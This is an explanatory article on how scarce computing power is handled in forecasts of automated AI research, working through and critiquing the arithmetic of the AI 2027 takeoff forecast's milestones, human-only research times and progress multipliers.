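# How compute constraints are modelled in forecasts of AI research progress

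## What does computing power do in AI research?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that a set of computer chips can carry out. Researchers measure it in operations or in numbers of chips of a given type. An AI company uses compute to train its models and to serve them to customers. It also uses a good deal for research, because researchers test their ideas in smaller training runs before committing to a large and expensive one. Forecasters of AI progress have to account for this research use in particular, because AI systems may soon supply far more research labour than any company has ever had, while new chips still depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

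The labour side of AI research is already changing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to an AI system that designs its own successor, and adds in passing the condition "given enough compute".

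Some forecasters of this process estimate how long human researchers would need to reach a milestone without AI help, then divide that time by how many times faster the research goes with it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, got its later dates in roughly this way. Forecasters can account for a shortage of compute by lengthening the human research time or lowering the speed-up, but they can also leave it out unintentionally.

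### One idea on its way to a training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the difficult passages came last. Eight researchers interviewed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes much longer. She has to write the code before the project can go any further. Then she tries the idea in a very small run, mainly to find bugs.

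Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sketch a typical month at a leading AI company in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. One big training run takes most of the chips, and the company divides the rest among its teams. Each team does about one small training run a week, and its members do runs to find bugs in between. The better ideas go on to larger trials, and those that succeed go into the big run. A researcher may have to wait for chips that another team is using, and then for her own run to finish its calculations. She and her colleagues still have to argue about what the results mean. The waits are longer for larger runs, and Chan and colleagues estimate that current frontier training runs can take three months or more.

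People also have to supervise training and evaluation runs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the research cycle of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and gives this work its own category. It includes monitoring runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and keeping large clusters of chips working and in use.

Companies test ideas in stages because compute is scarce, but this works only to the extent that small trials predict the results of large ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how well they do. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. If trials have to grow along with frontier models, each new generation of ideas takes more compute to test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence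 Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions about whether labour can replace compute, depending on whether they assume trials have to grow in this way.

### Three claims on the same chips

Training compute is the computing power a company uses to train a model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas, excluding the main training run and serving customers. A newer use of compute is running AI systems that do research themselves, writing the code and reading the results.

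Outsiders have only rough figures for the split. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, the running of finished models. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released.

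This differs from Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which the big run takes most of the chips. The two don't measure quite the same thing, since Denain and Wu measure spending and count only the runs behind released models as final runs. A company with most of its chips in one training run can more than double its experiments by postponing the run, whereas moving OpenAI's 2024 spending on final runs to everything else would have increased that other spending by about a tenth.

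AI researchers, by contrast, look cheap in chips. Chan and colleagues work out how many of them one company could run. OpenAI alone, they reckon, can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments in which language models read and write. In one set of tests of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a limit of eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing gives

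10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or twenty million researcher-days of work per day. The authors allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Even the bottom of their range, two million, dwarfs the few thousand researchers whom a frontier company employs. Nothing comparable happens to experiment compute. Twenty million researchers would have the same chips to test their ideas on as the few thousand had, or slightly fewer, since the AI researchers occupy some of them.

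### Software progress and how forecasters measure it

AI improves through more chips and through software progress, which means improvements in algorithms, data and methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute, and new algorithms need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. The research organisation Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, and assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress.

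Some software advances let a company do an old task more cheaply, and others let it do something no model could do before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to weigh these against each other in a single measure.

Software progress comes from people who run experiments, and some are much better at it than others. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It matters for compute because a researcher with good taste wastes fewer runs. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's terms, someone with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same algorithmic advance.

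The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much software progress in one week as it otherwise would in five. The comparison assumes no significant scaling of compute in either case, so the multiplier applies to software progress and not to AI progress as a whole. If software and growing compute each contribute half of current progress, and compute keeps growing at its current pace, a multiplier of 5 speeds up overall progress by a factor of (5 + 1) / 2 = 3.

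### What happens when coding becomes 100 times faster

Take a project that spends half its time coding and half waiting for experiments, and let an AI system do the coding 100 times faster. As a share of the old duration, the project now takes

0.5 / 100 + 0.5 = 0.505,

so it runs 1 / 0.505 ≈ 1.98 times as fast. Instantaneous coding would only raise that to 2. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law: the part of a process that nobody has accelerated sets a ceiling on the whole.

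Even the factor of two assumes that the project can get about twice as much chip time a week, since it now runs about twice as many experiments. One project can take that time from other projects, but a whole company can't if every team has the same fast coders and the chips were already busy. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, the chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code. In such a company, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting for chips. Real companies do have some slack, but it is limited. Denain and Wu note that research workloads leave chips idle between runs, and that failed jobs and debugging lower their use further, all of which tireless AI engineers might reduce.

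The project can therefore go much more than twice as fast only if the experiments themselves change. If researchers can learn the same thing from runs half as long, the project takes 0.005 + 0.25 = 0.255 of its old duration and goes 3.9 times as fast. If better taste lets them reach the same advance with half as many experiments, and so half the coding, the gain is about the same. Either change also helps the company with the full queue, provided the shorter runs use no more chips at a time, because each advance then uses half the chip time.

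Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection from Amdahl's law by arguing that the share of time researchers spend on a task today doesn't cap the speed-up, because an AI system with far better judgment about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress without shortening any experiment. This reasoning is valid, but it leaves open how much better the judgment can get. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, fairly sets out the sceptics' reply that such savings may need AI systems already smarter than human researchers, in which case an intelligence explosion can't begin until those systems exist.

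Forecasters disagree widely about the size of the effect. For an AI system that matches the best human coders, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a progress multiplier of 5. For full automation of AI research, with 900 times the human labour, Forethought gives a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about the same 900-fold increase with five researchers at leading AI companies, who thought that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. All of these multipliers are far below 900, so everyone involved expects a bottleneck to some degree.

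### Fixed chips and slower-growing chips

People use "compute constraint" to describe two very different situations. In the first, labour multiplies while the stock of compute stays fixed. In the second, the stock of compute keeps growing, but more slowly than before.

A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips has 100 chips per researcher. If AI systems multiply its research labour by 900, each researcher, human or AI, has only about a ninth of a chip. The company then has to find out how much the extra labour helps when it can test so few of the resulting ideas. Compute can also be a constraint without the AI researchers. If the same company expected to triple its chips every year but can only double them, after two years it has 400,000 chips instead of 900,000. It has more chips than before, but it can't train as large a model or run as many experiments as the old trend would have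 allowed.

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving software on existing hardware, so forecasts of one assume a fixed stock of compute. Forethought's model holds compute constant for this reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the research would take humans who have a fixed supply of hardware and may not train any system with more operations than the last one took.

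*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines the effect of slower growth in compute. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. There is little sign of a slowdown in current budgets. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that the build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, which would require dramatic changes in the economy.

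### Why the past doesn't settle the matter

It is hard to tell from the historical record how much of past software progress came from researchers and how much from experiment compute, because the two grew together. Suppose that a company's researchers, chips and pace of software progress all doubled every year. Giving researchers all the credit would fit that record perfectly, but so would giving it all to chips or splitting it evenly, however many years of such growth were recorded. The three explanations lead to different predictions if research labour then grows tenfold while the chips stay the same. Software progress would be ten times as fast if researchers deserve all the credit, no faster if chips do, and about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten) if the credit is split evenly.

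Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces come from a period of rapid compute scaling, and may attribute gains to research effort that were possible only because of the additional compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance a lot when training compute is high but only a little when it is low. They conclude that with a fixed stock of chips, the returns to research effort would be lower than history suggests, although other gaps in the data could push the estimates the other way. A research note by two economists at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists training compute, inference compute and experiments as separate possible bottlenecks. The economists call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship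 of all.

Readers of a forecast that divides human research time by a multiplier need to check whether compute limits are included in the research time, the multiplier, or neither. The research time is harder to check because forecasters often estimate it by intuition. Kokotajlo and Lifland tell themselves to imagine fixed hardware, but anyone's intuition about how long AI research takes comes from years in which the number of chips kept growing, so human-only estimates may leave the limit out. If they do, the type of mistake still matters, because a forecaster who forgets about chips and one who assumes a faster trend in capabilities may arrive at the same early date but need different corrections.

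## How did AI 2027 turn human-only research time into dates?

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates how long a company would take to get from an AI system that can do all of its coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland placed two milestones in between. For each gap, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap. A simulation then converted these estimates into calendar time. The median time from the coding system to superintelligence was about one year.

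The forecast assumes a starting date of March 2027, which it takes from the scenario. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) covers the years before that point and gives the forecasters' overall medians for the first milestone as 2028, 2030 and 2033, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in all their models. The dates for the later milestones depend on this early start.

### The four milestones

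A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and more cheaply. The definition requires that an AI company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many SC agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the best researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments.

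A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. The gap is a ratio, so doubling it means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's labour is worth three times the median researcher's, a SIAR's labour is worth 3² = 9 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is defined similarly, but it covers every cognitive task and uses the best and median professionals in a whole field instead of one company.

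Kokotajlo and Lifland ignore time spent waiting for experiments when they measure how fast an agent completes a task. The milestones therefore don't account for scarce compute, so either the human-only time or the progress multiplier must account for it.

### Four years from coder to researcher

To estimate the human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a company has just built an SC but may not use it for research. The number of human researchers, the hardware and the maximum size of a training run stay fixed. AI systems can still generate training data or be the subjects of experiments, but they can't help choose, design or carry out the experiments.

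The time human researchers would need to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on what the superhuman coder (SC) lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the SC lacks nothing important, in which case the time is zero years. They point out that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate, and that an AI might gain research skill along with coding skill.

With 25% probability, the SC needs only new training environments, meaning sets of tasks on which a model practises, and these take no more compute than the old ones. The authors guess 2 years for this case, with an 80% interval of 1 to 4. (An 80% interval is a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value.)

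AI 2027 assigns another 30% probability to the new environments needing much more compute, perhaps because teams of agents have to practise on very long research projects. The rules forbid a larger training run, so the researchers would first have to make their algorithms efficient enough for the training to fit within the available compute. The estimate for this is about 5 years, with an interval of 2 to 15. This is the only case in which a shortage of training compute explicitly causes the delay.

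In the remaining 30%, the obstacle is scientific. For example, researchers may need to learn from much less data than coders do, and research is harder to score than a program that can be checked with tests. The guess is again about 5 years, with an interval of 2 to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that such barriers take years rather than decades to overcome, and cite the roughly ten years of progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero.

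AI 2027 combines the cases into a 15% chance of 0 years and otherwise a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. Under the lognormal, taking less than half the median time is as likely as taking more than twice the median. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and AI 2027 tries to allow for that by intuition for this first gap.

### How 4 years became 19 and then 95

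Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate for the later gaps, because nobody has experience of research beyond the level of the best humans. They assume that each doubling of the total human labour spent on improving AI algorithms multiplies the value of an AI's labour by the same factor.

They estimate that the total will stand at about 10 years of research, counted at the 2025 pace, when AI first matches the company's median researcher. Humans would need about 5 more years to get from there to an SAR. This is the earlier 4 years plus an allowance for the short stretch between the median researcher and the SC. Total effort therefore grows from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. Since the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large by definition, total effort has to grow by that factor twice more:

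15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75.

This is the source of the forecast's 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR takes *x* years instead of 5, the general formula is

(10 + x) × ((10 + x) / 10)² − (10 + x).

AI 2027 gives an 80% interval for *x* of 1 to 25 years. Putting those two values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380. The published interval is so wide because the formula magnifies the uncertainty about this one number.

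The upper end also looks too high by AI 2027's own figures. Its derivation puts the 90th percentile for the gap from SC to SAR at 20 years, but the main forecast puts it at 10. If *x* were 13, those 10 years plus the largest allowance for the stretch before the SC, the formula would give about 99 years.

For the last gap, from SIAR to ASI, they count in units of the previous one. Outclassing a whole field instead of one company's staff takes a bit less than one unit, and extending the ability from AI research to all cognitive tasks takes about half a unit. They arrive at 1.25 and raise it to 1.5 to allow for changing returns, with an interval of 0.3 to 7.5. One unit multiplied total effort by 1.5² = 2.25, so 1.5 units multiply it by 2.25^1.5 = 3.375. Starting from 33.75 years of accumulated research, humans would need

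33.75 × 3.375 − 33.75 ≈ 80 years.

The simulation varies all the inputs together and gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before ASI if training compute never grew.

These estimates are very sensitive to the assumption that the step from median researcher to SAR takes 5 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through a case in which it takes 10 years, and the next gap then takes 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years instead of 19. Carrying the same case forward to ASI gives 560 years instead of 80, so doubling the time humans need for the first step makes the last step take seven times as long.

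### Returns to research effort

The rate at which effort turns into ability has a standard symbol, r. It is the number of doublings in output gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. An increase from 10 to 15 years of research is log₂(1.5) = 0.585 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the progress multiplier to grow about fivefold over the same step, which is log₂(5) = 2.32 doublings. Dividing gives

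r = 2.32 / 0.585 ≈ 4.

AI 2027 defines r by the value of the AI's labour but calculates it from the multiplier, which a shortage of chips would lower.

Once AI does all the research, r determines whether research speed doubles faster each time. To double the speed, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes more work than the one before, but the AI systems now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. With r = 4 this ratio is 0.59, so the doublings speed up. With r = 1 every doubling takes the same time. With r below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last, and AI improving its own software can't produce an explosion on fixed hardware.

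A value of 4 is high. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff with a similar assumption, used 2 as his best guess in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the disagreement is mainly about new capabilities. Davidson starts from how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old system. This measure can miss abilities that the old algorithm would have needed far more compute to reach, or would never have reached. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough.

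Their argument reasonably supports a higher r than the efficiency data imply, but it doesn't establish how much higher. The figure of 4 comes from a guess that humans would need 5 years. If they would need 10, the same calculation gives 2.3.

### From research years to calendar time

If AI multiplied the pace of software progress by a constant 5, 4 human-only years would take 4 / 5 = 0.8 calendar years, but the multiplier rises as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland, relying partly on surveys of researchers, assign a multiplier of 5 to the SC, 25 to the SAR, 250 to the SIAR and 2,000 to ASI. They let it rise exponentially between milestones, so halfway from SC to SAR it is √(5 × 25) ≈ 11.

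They obtained their results by simulation and published no formula, but it is possible to reconstruct one from this description. Suppose the gap takes *T* human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*. When a fraction *p* of the work is done, the multiplier is a(b/a)^p. A small piece of work that would take humans *T* d*p* years then takes *T* d*p* divided by that multiplier. Adding up all the pieces from p = 0 to p = 1 gives

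t = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the first gap this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / ln(5) ≈ 0.40 years. The other two work the same way:

| Gap | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar years from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
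| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The 15% chance of zero explains the difference in the first row. When those cases are included, the median human-only time falls from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula gives 0.34 years. At the 90th percentile it gives 0.96 years, and AI 2027 published 0.95, so the reconstruction is probably close to the original simulation. AI 2027 also gives 56 calendar years as the upper end for SAR to SIAR, which is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts 380 human-only years to only 5.9 calendar years, which fits the 2034 date at the late end of AI 2027's range for the SIAR.

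Doubling the human-only time in this formula doubles the calendar time, and so does halving both multipliers. A forecaster who adjusted both the human-only time and the multipliers for the same chip shortage would therefore count the shortage twice.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why the human-only time can be divided by the multiplier. The multiplier compares AI-assisted researchers with unaided ones at the same stage of the work, when both have the same easy ideas left to find. The human-only time already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the multiplier doesn't need to account for it.

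### The resulting dates

Starting from March 2027, the simulation put the SAR in July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. It put the SIAR in November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) and ASI in April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100). In the scenario itself, ASI arrives in December 2027. The authors kept adjusting the forecast after settling the story, and Lifland told AXRP that changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work.

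The three published medians add up to nine months, but April 2028 is thirteen months after the start. Each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, which usually makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the medians. The model also assumes that a long first gap tends to go with a long second one.

The simulation used fixed multipliers, so all of the spread in these intervals comes from the human-only times. A forecaster who is also unsure about the multipliers should have wider intervals. The simulation also assumed no growth in compute. This matters little if ASI takes a year, but the late end of the range extends past 2100 and assumes that training never uses more compute than was available in 2027.

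FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates. Its four forecasters expected the step from SC to SAR to take 0.55 years, compared with the authors' 0.3. For SAR to SIAR, three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years, compared with the authors' 19, yet they expected the step to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Dividing the median human-only time by the median calendar time implies an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 64 in the authors' version. The comparison is rough because there were so few forecasters, but they evidently thought the research itself was easier and doubted that AI would speed it up so much.

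Slow experiments may explain at least part of the difference. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) write that experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results, which FutureSearch treated as a significant bottleneck. FutureSearch also expected companies to put revenue ahead of the race to automate research, and governments to have more time to intervene, both of which may also contribute to the difference.

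Lifland now considers the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to even ask about them. Kokotajlo based some of the estimates on his own ideas, and Lifland made rough extrapolations from those to the later milestones.

In December 2025 the two authors and their colleagues replaced the forecast with a new model that includes growth in compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces the new model, calls the old estimate of r crude and says the old model used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, not 4. These lower values appear to belong to the later gaps. From SAR to SIAR the multiplier rises tenfold while total research grows from 15 years to 34, which implies an r of about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI the multiplier rises eightfold while the total grows from 34 years to 129, which implies 1.56. In the old forecast, then, r fell steeply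 as AI improved but stayed above 1 up to superintelligence, so progress in the median case kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

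## How do AI 2027's progress multipliers allow for scarce compute?

AI 2027 accounts for the compute limit most explicitly in its progress multipliers. Since Kokotajlo and Lifland allow almost no growth in compute, a multiplier of 25 means that the same chips produce 25 times as much software progress in a week. It is hard to estimate how much more progress extra labour can get from the same chips. When Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the forecast, nobody had seen a company with so much extra labour, so they relied on guesses and small surveys.

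### From 100 times faster coding to a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder (SC) would make coding as a whole about 100 times faster. In their typical month, the chips are already busy, so the gains have to come from using them better. Their list of factors behind these gains doesn't include the hours saved on coding.

| Factor | Guessed effect on research speed | Midpoint |
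|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on one project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Less diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The largest factor comes from moving chips between projects. If a company today gave its best team all of its chips instead of 20%, the team might go only 1.5 times faster rather than 5, because most of the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder (SC), the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends, so the team could go about 5 times faster.

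But the other teams get no chips in the meantime. Suppose five projects share the chips equally and each makes progress in proportion to its share. Giving all the chips to one project makes it 5 times as fast and stops the other four, so the company gains only if the chosen project is worth more than the average of the five. A gain of 1.5 to 3 times means the chosen project is worth 1.5 to 3 times the average.

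The company can run more experiments by making each one smaller, and it can shift towards research that needs little compute. But some methods work only at scale. A researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have abandoned it.

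To reduce waste, SCs could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it overnight and stop it once the result is clear. The gain is probably smallest for the experiments that use the most compute, because researchers already remove most bugs in small trial runs, according to Forethought's interviewees. SCs could also write more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once. But they are copies of one another and may share blind spots, which is why the last factor is below 1.

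Multiplying the midpoints gives

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8.

Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. The published 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 follows from the ranges if the errors in the five guesses are independent, but they probably aren't. Someone who is too optimistic about smaller experiments is likely to be too optimistic about reducing waste as well, because both guesses depend on how much room there is to use chips more efficiently. Kokotajlo and Lifland do say that their overall uncertainty is larger than the interval.

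AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders instead of the 5.8 its method produces. One reason for a higher figure is that superhuman coders would also help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. Two reasons for a lower figure are that the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected, and that the same method produces an implausible answer for the next milestone.

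### Three answers for the superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland picture the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also chooses the experiments, as a workforce of 50,000 agents. They estimate its effect on research progress in three ways.

The first method extends the list of factors with further gains from reallocating chips, catching mistakes and shrinking experiments, and with two gains in research taste, one from the quantity of thought (2 to 8) and one from its quality (1.5 to 5). Multiplying these by the superhuman coder's multiplier gives 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. AI 2027 says this feels too high. It puts more trust in the other two methods, which give 26 and 24, and settles on 25.

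The method used for the SC's multiplier therefore gives a multiplier for the SAR about 17 times AI 2027's preferred figure. Multiplying many guesses together can easily produce an error this large. The method adds seven new factors, and if each were 50% too high, the result would be too high by a factor of 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.

### What researchers could do with a thirtieth of the compute

The second method begins with a company that replaces each of its researchers with a digital copy working 30 times faster. A copy does a month's work in one day, but the chips still do only one day's calculations, so each copy has a thirtieth of the compute that the human had for the same amount of work.

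To estimate how much scarce compute would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 20% faster and 37% said more than twice as fast. The median was between those two figures, towards the higher one. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median answer was 1.18 times as fast.

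The Slack poll also asked a more relevant question, which was how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of its current speed, with answers from 20% to 100%. One person gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work, which AI 2027 counted as two of the six data points. AI 2027 then lowered the 60% to 40%, because safety research seemed to need less compute than the Twitter respondents' work, which might in turn need less than research at leading companies. Lowering the figure is reasonable, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

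The next step goes from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. The simplest assumption is a constant elasticity, under which every tenfold cut in compute multiplies research speed by the same factor, here 0.4. A thirtyfold cut is log₁₀(30) = 1.477 tenfold cuts, so research runs at

0.4^1.477 ≈ 0.258

of the speed it would have with full compute. The copies are 30 times faster, which gives 30 × 0.258 ≈ 7.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland print this formula in a footnote but state its result as 22% instead of 26%. Their version gives 30 × 0.22 = 6.6, which they round to 7.

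This slip matters much less than the choice of 40%. With the poll's median of 60%, the same formula gives 14, and with the lowest answer of 20% it gives 2.8. There is also some reason to doubt that the elasticity is constant. The Slack respondents expected ten times the compute to make them only 1.18 times faster, but a tenth of the compute to make them 1.67 times slower. Compute apparently matters more to them as it becomes scarcer. If that pattern continues below a tenth of the compute, a thirtieth would leave research at less than 26% of full speed.

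Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about a further adjustment. AI systems don't sleep, so they arguably work 60 or 100 times faster than people, and Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo keeps it at 7, partly because the poll was about having ten times less compute and he doesn't want to extrapolate its results that far.

Three more factors turn the imaginary company into one with SARs:

- The company has 30 times as many researchers as well as faster ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this triples the pace (1.5 to 6), because the extra labour can design and monitor each experiment more carefully and pursue theory that needs few chips.
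- Every researcher is now as good as the company's best, which they estimate multiplies the pace by 2.5 (1.25 to 5).
- The copies lack the diversity of a human staff, for which they guess a factor between 0.25 and 0.95, or about 0.49 at the midpoint.

The result is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26. Starting from the poll's unadjusted 60% would give about 52, and starting from the lowest answer would give about 10.

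### Five interviews about a 900-fold workforce

The third method uses Forethought's five interviews from March 2024. They concern an imagined company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and worked 30 times faster, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. The copies ran on their own chips, so they took no compute away from experiments.

Of the five researchers, the most cautious thought that three years of progress would then take two years, and the boldest thought that 60 years of progress would take three. One expected a tenfold speed-up over the next three years' worth of progress, but only about a threefold speed-up over ten years' worth. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The five disagreed about how much AI could ease this bottleneck, with estimates of the gain ranging from 10% to a factor of 5 for better experiment design, and from almost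 nothing to a factor of 100 for better allocation of people and chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the overall answers as a speed-up of about 5. They double this because the question was about all AI progress and software accounts for about half of it, then multiply by 2.5 because SARs are as good as the best researchers. This gives about 25, and their simulation gives 24. Doubling slightly overestimates the software multiplier. If growing compute supplies the other half of progress at an unchanged pace, an overall speed-up of 5 implies a software multiplier of 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, not 10.

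The same interviews provide a check on multiplying factors together. The researchers' estimates for particular improvements, such as bug-free experiments, multiply to about 14, but their direct estimates of the overall speed-up average about 5. If the 5.8 for the SC were too high by the same proportion, the SC's multiplier would be about 2. This correction is very rough, because the interviews were about full automation and used a somewhat different list of factors. Together with the 417, though, it suggests that the SC's multiplier is more likely to be below 5 than above it.

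Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely. Both include the same factor of 2.5, but without it they still give 10.4 and 9.6. More importantly, both include large adjustments that the authors chose, and the 90% intervals run from 8 to 139 and from 5 to 112. Two medians with such wide intervals can easily be close by chance.

None of the samples is strong. Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Astral Codex Ten describes the case for large speed-ups as partly an armchair list of possibilities and partly surveys in which researchers "mostly said somewhat faster".

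A later METR (2025) survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) found disagreement about much smaller effects. Participants estimated how likely the growth of effective compute was to become three times faster if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought this more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. A threefold acceleration corresponds to a software multiplier of only about 5, which AI 2027 assigns to a system that just writes code.

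Such assumptions strongly affect forecast dates. When the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years, mainly because it changed how it modelled the automation of AI research.

### Research taste beyond the human range

A shortage of chips soon limits what more labour alone can achieve, so Kokotajlo and Lifland base the later multipliers of 250 and 2,000 almost entirely on better research taste.

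Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI 2027's forecasting team asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast, while the team had expected 4. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25. The SAR's factor of 2.5 is the square root of the survey's 6.25, which assumes that today's mixed staff are halfway between the two companies.

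A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two such gaps better than an SAR. Using the figure for taste alone, the improvement is

3.25² ≈ 10.6,

or about 10, and 25 × 10 = 250. Squaring makes the result sensitive to the survey. If the gap in taste were 2, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100, and if it were 5, the multiplier would be 625. For the step to artificial superintelligence (ASI), the authors start from 10^1.25 ≈ 18 and lower it to 8 because they expect returns to fall. This gives 250 × 8 = 2,000.

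Within the human range, the survey allows for scarce compute because AI 2027 assumes that the two companies have the same compute budget. Beyond that range, AI 2027 has to assume that the gains continue at the same rate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the best possible choice of experiments could be at least 1,000 times better than that of top humans. They argue that differences in people's taste in choosing experiments show no sign of levelling off among the best. They also reason that a thousand Earths would probably contain someone with much better taste than anyone alive, and that possible AI designs vary far more than human brains do.

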